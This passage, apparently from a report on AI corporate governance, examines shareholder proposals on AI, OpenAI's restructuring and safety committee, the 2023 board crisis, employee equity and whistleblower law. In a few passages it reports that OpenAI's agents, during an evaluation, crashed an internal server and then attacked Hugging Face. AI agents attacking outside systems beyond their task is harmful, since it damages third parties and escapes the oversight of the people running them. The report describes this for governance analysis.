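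Hart and Zingales think it is legitimate to worry that directors will present self-interest as ethics. They would keep directors answerable to shareholders and have shareholders say what they want besides money. Online polls are cheap, and requiring proposals to have the backing of perhaps 5% of the shares would keep out frivolous ones. Directors would then answer to a definite group, but people who own no shares would get only as much protection as shareholders chose to give them.

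### Shareholder proposals on AI

American shareholders can ask a company to put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting, though the vote usually does not bind the board. For a long time, companies could exclude proposals about moral questions. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder's proposal to desegregate its buses. The SEC later made an exception for matters of significant policy, and lawyers still dispute its limits.

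Proposals about AI are now a regular part of shareholder meetings. Subodh Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* summarizes a review by ISS, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote. Most proposals concerned social questions such as privacy, child safety, misinformation and jobs. A smaller number asked for board oversight of AI or dealt with data centres' use of energy and water. In 2025 the number of environmental and social proposals fell sharply, but the number on AI did not.

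Shareholder support for AI proposals has been low and is falling. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which receive most of these proposals, average support was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). ISS, which like Glass Lewis sells voting advice to investors, found a smaller decline up to 2025, but it counted a wider set of proposals, including some that never mention AI but were filed at companies whose business depends on it. Support was also low elsewhere. An AI proposal at IBM received 2.4% in 2026, according to Boardroom Alpha (2026).

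Founders' votes explain part of this. At the time of the 2026 meetings, shareholders other than the founders held 47.1% of the votes at Alphabet and 39.2% at Meta. If the founders cast all their votes against a proposal, support among the other shareholders is the reported support divided by that share.

| Proposal in 2026 | Reported support (Glass Lewis) | Support outside the founders, if they all voted no |
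|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: assess risks from the data used for AI | 12.3% | about 26% |
| Meta: assess risks from the data used for AI | 10.2% | about 26% |
| Alphabet: make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | about 8% |
| Alphabet: one vote for every share | 31.2% | about 66% |
| Meta: one vote for every share | 26.5% | about 68% |

Outside investors clearly wanted equal votes and could not get them. But about three quarters of them declined to back the AI proposals, so these would have failed even if no founder had held a veto. Support was similarly low at Amazon, which has no such controlling founder. Its most popular AI proposal, on whether data centres would prevent it from meeting its emissions targets, received 18.4%, close to the support the same idea got from outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta.

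These votes are weak evidence of whether investors would accept a delay for safety tests. None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes called for a company to hold back a model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had public shareholders who could propose it. Glass Lewis thinks the results show that shareholders are reluctant to overrule the board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. A proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon received 0.001% of the vote.

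Shareholders can also be less sure that their proposals will reach the ballot. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that SEC staff stopped ruling on whether companies may exclude particular proposals for the 2026 season, and that submissions to American companies fell from 951 to about 789. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still reached a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote.

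### Why the largest investors retreated

The best hope for restraint by shareholders was the rise of huge funds that own a slice of nearly every listed company. Suppose that 60% of the harm from the AI accident in the testing example would fall on other companies in such a fund's portfolio. Running the tests would save the developer $10 million in expected payments and save the other companies $60 million in expected losses. For the fund, the tests would be worth $70 million and cost $50 million, so it should want the delay that the developer rejects. Some of the developer's lost sales would also go to rivals in the fund's portfolio.

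*Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (Roe, 2026) examines what happened when such funds applied this reasoning to climate change and diversity. BlackRock, the world's largest investment manager, supported more than 45% of environmental and social proposals in 2020–21 but only 4% in 2023–24. Overall investor support only halved, so a decline in the quality of proposals cannot explain most of BlackRock's drop in support.

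Roe gives a political explanation, that Congress had rejected measures such as a carbon tax because the oil industry and many voters opposed them. Supporters of investor pressure had instead blamed gridlock in the American government and thought shareholders could fill the gap. In Roe's account, the opponents of those measures turned on the funds once the funds' efforts became visible. Texas and other states withdrew money from BlackRock, summoned fund executives to hearings and sued. In 2026 Vanguard, another of the largest fund managers, paid $29.5 million to settle one of these suits and agreed not to press companies to cut their carbon emissions.

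The timing supports him to some extent. Investor activism grew under a president who opposed its aims and shrank under one who shared them, the opposite of what we would expect if activism simply followed election results. Friedman objected in 1970 that activist shareholders were trying to get by undemocratic means what they could not win in elections. Roe does not address whether this approach is wrong, but argues that for now it does not work.

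Roe does not discuss AI, but his argument implies that the outcome of investor pressure on AI companies depends on why governments have not already required what the investors want. If legislators have not got round to passing a rule that most voters would accept, such as a duty to run promised safety tests, funds could press for it without much backlash. A demand to slow down AI development would be harder to win, because the industry and its allies in government could fight it as the oil states fought BlackRock.

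## What did investors and attorneys general each get from OpenAI's restructuring?

OpenAI is the clearest case of investors changing an AI company's structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, with no owners and no shares to sell. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave $38 million in its first years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). By 2019 its leaders wanted billions for computing power and staff.

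### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI set up a commercial subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes, while the nonprofit's board kept control. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to an agreed multiple of their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, was 100 times their investment. Their paperwork opened with a warning that the company's duty to its charter came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

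Microsoft's profit cap seems to have been far lower than the 100-fold cap people often apply to it, which would have let it earn $1.3 trillion on the roughly $13 billion it had put into OpenAI by early 2023. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not in the first round. At Musk's 2026 trial against OpenAI, his lawyer produced a January 2023 Microsoft memo that projected a return of $92 billion, about seven times the investment, according to GeekWire. A footnote showed an increase of 20% a year from 2025.

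The footnote matches press reports from 2023, collected in the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, that the cap would rise by 20% a year. At that rate $92 billion doubles in four years and passes $1.4 trillion after fifteen, which is more than the 100-fold cap would have allowed. According to the post, OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. In 2019 the company had said publicly that it expected later investors to get lower multiples than the first ones. They did, but a cap that grows this fast soon limits very little. If the reports are right, loosening the caps in private was arguably more misleading than abolishing them in public two years later.

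### The plan to end nonprofit control

Fortune (2024) reported that some investors might have declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure and the limit on their profits, even though the caps had been loosened. The investors who supplied $6.6 billion in late 2024 had more leverage, because if OpenAI did not convert, their money would become debt that it owed whether or not it ever made a profit. In December OpenAI (2024) announced that it was reviewing its structure, and said that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

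OpenAI first planned to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and end the nonprofit's oversight of it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because OpenAI was a charity. Delaware's, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in his state. They could therefore bargain for people who had no shares in OpenAI and no contract with it. Neither relied on a law about AI, and neither would have had this power if OpenAI had started as a business, as Anthropic did.

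In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. But in a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with its legal obligations and that many of its critics' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

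### What the investors got

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the commercial company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them own the same ordinary stock, with no cap on its value. The Foundation also has a warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

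Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Let *C* be the sum of all the caps and *V* the total that the company ever pays out. Under a simplified version of the old terms, the nonprofit received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was below *C*. Under the new terms, it receives 0.26*V*. The nonprofit therefore gains if *V* is below *C*/0.74 and loses if *V* is above it. OpenAI never published *C*, but if it was $500 billion, the break-even point is about $676 billion.

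| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms (without the warrant) |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gave up most of the money it would have received if AI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich, which was the case the cap was for. In exchange it got wealth that it can spend now. But the rising caps weaken the critics' complaint. If every cap had grown by 20% a year, $500 billion would have become about $7.7 trillion after fifteen years, and the nonprofit would have received nothing even in the table's last row. The nonprofit had probably already lost some of what it appeared to give up in 2025.

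The end of the caps also changed how much investors could lose from caution. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion when the deal closed, already more than the $92 billion in its memo plus a 20% rise. As an ordinary shareholder with 27%, Microsoft would bear about $11 million of the net $40 million cost of the two-week testing delay. An investor certain to reach a fixed cap would bear none of it, so it would have no financial reason to object. Few investors were certain of reaching their caps before 2025, so for most of them the change will matter more in the future than it did at the time.

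### What the attorneys general got

The attorneys general concentrated on who controls the company and how it makes decisions about safety, and they did not preserve the profit caps. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed contract, contains California's terms. Delaware's terms are very similar.

The Foundation controls the commercial company through Class N shares, which carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors. These are separate from the ordinary shares that make up its 26% stake, so the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The Foundation can therefore spend its wealth on grants without losing control. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition that wants the SEC to delay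 OpenAI's public share offering, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully discloses its governance risks. One of these risks is that new investors would own shares in a company whose controller is legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price.

The memorandum leaves two gaps in the Foundation's control. It gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not use that word for the power to remove them, so other shareholders might also have a right to remove them. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material cut in the Class N rights, but the memorandum gives the attorney general no veto, so the attorney general would have to rely on general charity law to stop such a change.

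On safety and security questions, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. In the testing example, they could not count the $40 million as a reason to release early, but they could argue that a delay harms the mission by keeping a useful model from the public or letting a less careful rival get ahead. The rule also does not apply if managers treat a launch date as a commercial matter. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security question, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates who opposed the restructuring.

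The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the commercial company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get. A separate contract must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety decisions. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract, but the public has not seen it.

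California also obtained a promise that OpenAI would keep its headquarters in the state. The memorandum's preamble mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefit. California therefore had an economic interest in keeping OpenAI as well as a duty to protect the public, though nothing in the memorandum suggests that it traded safety terms for jobs.

### Who sits on both boards?

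The Foundation can overrule the commercial company only if its directors are willing to, and most of them also sit on the commercial company's board. When the deal closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman, and all but Kolter sat on both boards. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 the Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. Not For Private Gain notes that both men's companies are OpenAI customers.

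The attorneys general had required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint, within a year of the deal, a second director who sits only on its board. In September 2026, weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He also joined the safety committee. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit on both boards.

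Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors, including Kolter. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have left the commercial board. If it refers to the end of the one-year period allowed for compliance, he does. The second reading is more natural in a clause about the future, but the first would have reduced the overlap between the boards, which was presumably the clause's purpose.

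A company that wants a quiet board would have reason to worry about Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called these figures subjective beliefs. But he has no vote on the commercial company's board, and a large majority of the Foundation's directors still sit on both boards.

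### Has the committee used its power?

Kolter testified at Musk's trial that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said he had met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee affects decisions, but it doesn't show that the committee has ever ordered a halt against managers' wishes. Kolter did not publicly identify the models, and the requests may have come before the 2025 agreement, when the committee already had this power.

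The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test, and what is known about it is less encouraging. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's technical report, writes that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later, and the attack followed. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. A power to halt releases would not have helped, because OpenAI had not released the models, but the committee's remit also includes development.

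The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the commercial company is the part that "ensures safety". The researchers do work at the company, but his description poorly reflects what the attorneys general negotiated.

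### What the jury decided about Musk's claims

Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity he had helped to fund and enriching themselves, and accusing Microsoft of helping them. He asked the court to award up to $134 billion to the nonprofit, remove both men from their posts, and undo the 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. On 18 May 2026, a jury of nine in Oakland, California, took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

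The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cutoff dates for his claims. Those dates were August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors, whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves unjustly, or what role Microsoft had played, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports. The verdict did not clear OpenAI of misconduct or judge the terms that the attorneys general accepted in 2025.

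Musk was a poor representative of the public because he owns a competitor and had proposed taking control of OpenAI himself in 2018, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging it into Tesla. An attorney general has no rival business to protect. Bracy and Aguilar report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation of OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI need to change?

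OpenAI argues that donations could not have funded its work. Musk donated $38 million, about 0.3% of what Microsoft invested. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told LAist that the nonprofit form made it hard to raise capital and to pay staff in shares. When OpenAI gave up the plan to end nonprofit control, it said it could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted. Its lawyers argued at the trial that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

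Critics answer that the mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and that OpenAI need not build it first. In 2019 the company said it would merge with another organization that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritize. It needed capital on this scale because it chose to stay in the race. OpenAI could reply that a laboratory without leading models would have little influence over how others build them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the final deal "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

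Investor pressure explains the end of the caps well. Investors asked for ordinary shares, made $6.6 billion of investment conditional on getting them, and got them within about a year. Investor pressure is a weaker explanation for the attempt to end nonprofit control. The investors ended up with shares in a company that the nonprofit Foundation still controls, and OpenAI's value rose from about $500 billion at the closing to $852 billion by May 2026. They were evidently able to accept the Foundation's control, so either they had never insisted on ending it or they dropped that demand when the attorneys general objected. They may also have accepted it because they doubted that a Foundation board made up mostly of the company's own directors would often use its control against them.

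Staff gained along with investors because they hold the same uncapped shares. Brockman told the court that his stake was worth about $30 billion. These gains support the argument in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* that safeguards should cover everyone who is paid in equity. Microsoft supplied computing power as well as money, so its influence cannot be attributed to its shares alone. The conversion was public and two attorneys general consented to it, so it was misconduct only if OpenAI deceived its early donors, a question the jury never reached.

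## Do employees and suppliers restrain a company or push it toward profit?

In 2023, the company's staff overruled OpenAI's board with Microsoft's help, and those staff gained from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. If they were protecting the value of their shares, even a board that investors cannot remove is not free to put safety first. The episode is much weaker evidence that equity pushes a company toward profit if they had other reasons.

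### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, from the board and fired Altman as chief executive. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them and gave no example. Brockman resigned as president within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its computing supplier, had almost no warning.

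Investors spent Saturday trying to get Altman back. OpenAI had been about to let employees sell some of their shares to a group led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $80 billion or more, but his dismissal put the sale in doubt. According to press reports cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy staff shares and considering marking the company's equity down to zero.

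On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The talks failed, and the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as chief executive. During the crisis the directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, confirmed this in court in 2026.

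On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft "together with colleagues". The same day more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter to the board, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. They wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and demanded that the whole board resign and Altman return. Otherwise, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for them all (Fortune, 2023). Eventually 745 people signed, about 97% of the staff. Sutskever signed too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman.

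Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return, and by Wednesday 22 November he was chief executive again. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him, with Taylor as chair. The share sale went ahead and closed in February 2024.

### Trust or safety?

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI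 never released a full report, so the public has only a summary from a board that owed its seats to Altman's return.

Later testimony makes it harder to separate trust from safety. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. If she is right, Altman lied about a safety check. Fortune (2025) quotes Sutskever as saying that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button" for AI as capable as people. The directors may well have distrusted Altman partly because of what his dishonesty could mean for safety, though they never asked the staff to accept a safety measure.

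### Why workers and suppliers might want what investors want

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the directors' defeat to the way start-ups pay people. A start-up has little cash and banks rarely lend to it, so it gives shares to the workers it most needs, and sometimes to suppliers. Shares change what these people want. A worker who gets only a salary has reason to prefer a cautious employer, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds. If she also owns shares, she gains more from a successful gamble. In most industries the fear of unemployment would still make her careful, but a skilled AI researcher can find another job almost at once.

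The same reasoning applies to suppliers. A supplier waiting for payment wants the company to survive, and one that owns a stake also wants it to grow fast. Workers and suppliers can also halt the company by leaving, which ordinary shareholders cannot do. In 2023 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI could hardly work if Microsoft cut off its servers. On this view, superstakeholders have the investors' motive and much more leverage.

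Employees had a lot of money at stake in 2023. The delayed sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous sale. The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but the price rose by about 176%, to 276% of the old one. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the old price would have had about $2.8 million at the new one, and perhaps nothing if the company had collapsed. The chapter presents its account of the episode as speculation.

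### Did the shares decide it?

The evidence also fits several other motives. The directors had given the staff a one-sentence explanation for dismissing a successful chief executive. Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her fear of the company "completely blowing up". An employee with no shares could have had the same fear.

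Sutskever had one of the largest financial interests of anyone involved. His stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. The article also reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty. His shares cannot easily explain why he voted to dismiss Altman. They might explain why he changed his mind, but he told the court that he cared about the company and "didn't want it to be destroyed" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*).

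Some employees may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, and others out of fear. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Tasha McCauley, another of those directors, testified that the board had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Because 97% of the staff signed the letter, there are few non-signatories to compare them with. It would help to know whether employees with few shares signed later or less often than those with many, but nobody seems to have published the data.

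Microsoft's offer probably mattered as much as the staff's motives. Seven hundred people could threaten to leave together because the offer gave them somewhere to go. Leaving would have ruined the value of their OpenAI shares, so anyone who cared only about the shares would have wanted to threaten to leave without having to do it. Nadella testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse" and that he never demanded Altman's return. McCauley remembered Nadella wanting to restore things to how they had been.

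He also told the court that his priority was continuity for Microsoft's customers, many of whom used products built on OpenAI's models. A supplier with no stake in OpenAI would have had the same worry if its customers relied on OpenAI. Microsoft's shares fell when the news broke, which gave Nadella another reason to act quickly. The chapter argues that investors now judge the largest technology companies by their place in AI, so a supplier's own shareholders can push it to keep a developer growing. Amazon and Google, which have invested heavily in Anthropic, are in a similar position. No cloud provider appears to have withheld computing power from a major AI developer because of a safety concern.

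### A delay is not a collapse

The superstakeholder argument applies to more than the return of one chief executive. It also predicts that staff will resist safety measures that cost money, and will resist more strongly when the cost is higher.

An employee who owned 0.01% of OpenAI when it was worth $80 billion would have lost $8 million if the company had collapsed. The two-week testing delay in the earlier example, which costs a company a net $40 million, would cost her $4,000. She would probably not resign over that, and might be glad of the extra time to test. A long pause that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost her $800,000.

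Equity therefore gives staff little reason to oppose ordinary precautions and a strong reason to oppose drastic ones. That is still a problem for a safety board, which may most need its independence when a drastic measure is right. But not all employees act on their financial interest. In 2026, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, hundreds of its employees asked for AI development to slow down.

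### Do shares keep employees quiet?

Employees often know about misconduct before anyone else, so it matters whether owning shares makes them less likely to report it. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied stock options at 663 companies that shareholders had sued over false accounts between 1996 and 2011. These options give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so they are worth more when the share price rises.

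While they were misreporting, the accused companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. The accused companies that avoided a whistleblower's allegation had granted options on 2.44% of their shares, 78% more than the 1.37% at those that faced one. Fortune (2017) reported that grants fell by 32% after the misreporting stopped. It put the gap between accused and other companies at 14%, compared with the 54% implied by the simple averages, presumably because the 14% allows for other differences between them.

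Call and colleagues conclude that companies use stock options to discourage employees from speaking up. In a reply, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Richard Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". Fast-growing companies tend to pay in options and may also be more tempted to inflate their results, which would produce some of the same pattern even if no company meant to keep employees quiet. The sample also includes only companies that were sued, so it cannot show how options affect misconduct that never came to light.

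Whistleblowing does seem to reduce misreporting when it happens. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used cases obtained from the US government and found that companies accused by an employee misreported less afterwards than comparable ones. The effect lasted at least two years beyond the year of the allegation. These studies cover false accounts, not skipped safety tests. But news of a skipped test could also lower the share price, so an employee with shares would have a similar reason to keep quiet.

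Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares amounted to about 85% of his family's wealth. When the terms became public, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to equity, and some critics accused him of lying. OpenAI dropped the clause and told former staff it would not enforce it.

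The agreements were harsh and also legally risky, because an SEC rule forbids companies to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and it does not appear to have announced a case.

### What protests have changed

In the best-known employee protest, about 4,000 Google staff signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025.

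Military work divided the staff again in early 2026. More than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to rule out using its Gemini models for surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 from Google signed a public letter with similar aims. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was working on a Pentagon contract with the limits Anthropic wanted. That was a promise about a contract still under negotiation, and Altman may have had reasons other than the letter for making it.

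Resignations over safety have had less visible results. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company broke up the team he had led, which worked on keeping very capable AI under human control. Within weeks, Altman announced a Safety and Security Committee with himself in charge (Morris 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). The resignations may have led OpenAI to create the committee, which is probably the most that departing employees have achieved there. The attorneys general secured the committee's present powers.

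The departures did not protect the remaining safety staff. Rosie Campbell worked on an OpenAI team that studied the risks of advanced AI. She testified at Musk's trial that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team. She could have looked for another job there but saw none that would let her do the same work, so she left. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without that work.

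In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to hear them in Musk's lawsuit and accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission, according to a report on the Chinese news site Sina (2026). The next month, OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. The two attorneys general had far more power to force that reversal, and it is unclear whether the former employees had any effect.

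Two more researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would reward the company for making users dependent on it. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that it was hard to make sure an organization's values governed its actions. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* describes both departures but no policy change in response to either.

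### The revolt of 2026

Staff who stayed and organized have probably had more influence. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe a dispute that Brockman lost to the staff. The account begins on 1 June, when an executive showed employees a draft post on OpenAI's views on AI policy. Employees did not have to threaten to leave for Microsoft this time, although the dispute was apparently about politics rather than the release of a model.

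The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents made safety central to the protests. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and some formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that some employees then urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

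The executives responded within days. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down together with its rivals. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI models' capabilities to advance more slowly, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. Coxon's resignation had an effect that earlier ones lacked, probably because the attack had already alarmed many of his colleagues.

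A company that agrees to a slower pace commits to little until it delays something. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were planning share offerings, and both feared that a joint pause might break competition law. Altman had also made his offer depend on what rivals did. Still, 394 OpenAI employees, most of whom presumably held shares, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for a slower pace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes some of the industry's most sought-after researchers as the rebellion's leaders. According to the superstakeholder argument, these researchers have the most leverage and the most to lose from a delay. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the 394 signers were a small share of a company that by then employed thousands.

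That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the petition adopted. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety bodies, the three deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's working norms. They also say that former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts. The letter gives only one side of the dispute and does not establish that OpenAI punished them for dissent. But if their colleagues believe it did, fewer of them will speak up, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

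### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, also forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a few listed causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Employees may report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

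The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer in another department who sees that managers skipped a test. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer if she reported a violation of the law, but might not if she reported a danger that broke no law. Neither law gives much protection to someone who goes to a newspaper.

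In the testing example, the possible accident would do $10 billion of harm, well above the $1 billion threshold. A tester who told the attorney general that her managers had released the model early would still have to argue that a 1% chance was a "specific and substantial" danger. She would have a stronger case if the company had promised the tests in its published framework, because skipping them could itself violate SB 53. A company that words its framework vaguely therefore weakens protection for both its employees and the public.

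The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. Since August 2026 it has protected those who report breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office runs a channel for confidential reports. The directive protects disclosures to the press in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It does not protect people who report a danger that the AI Act allows. Most employees of the six main developers work in the United States, and a researcher dismissed in San Francisco could probably not rely on the directive.

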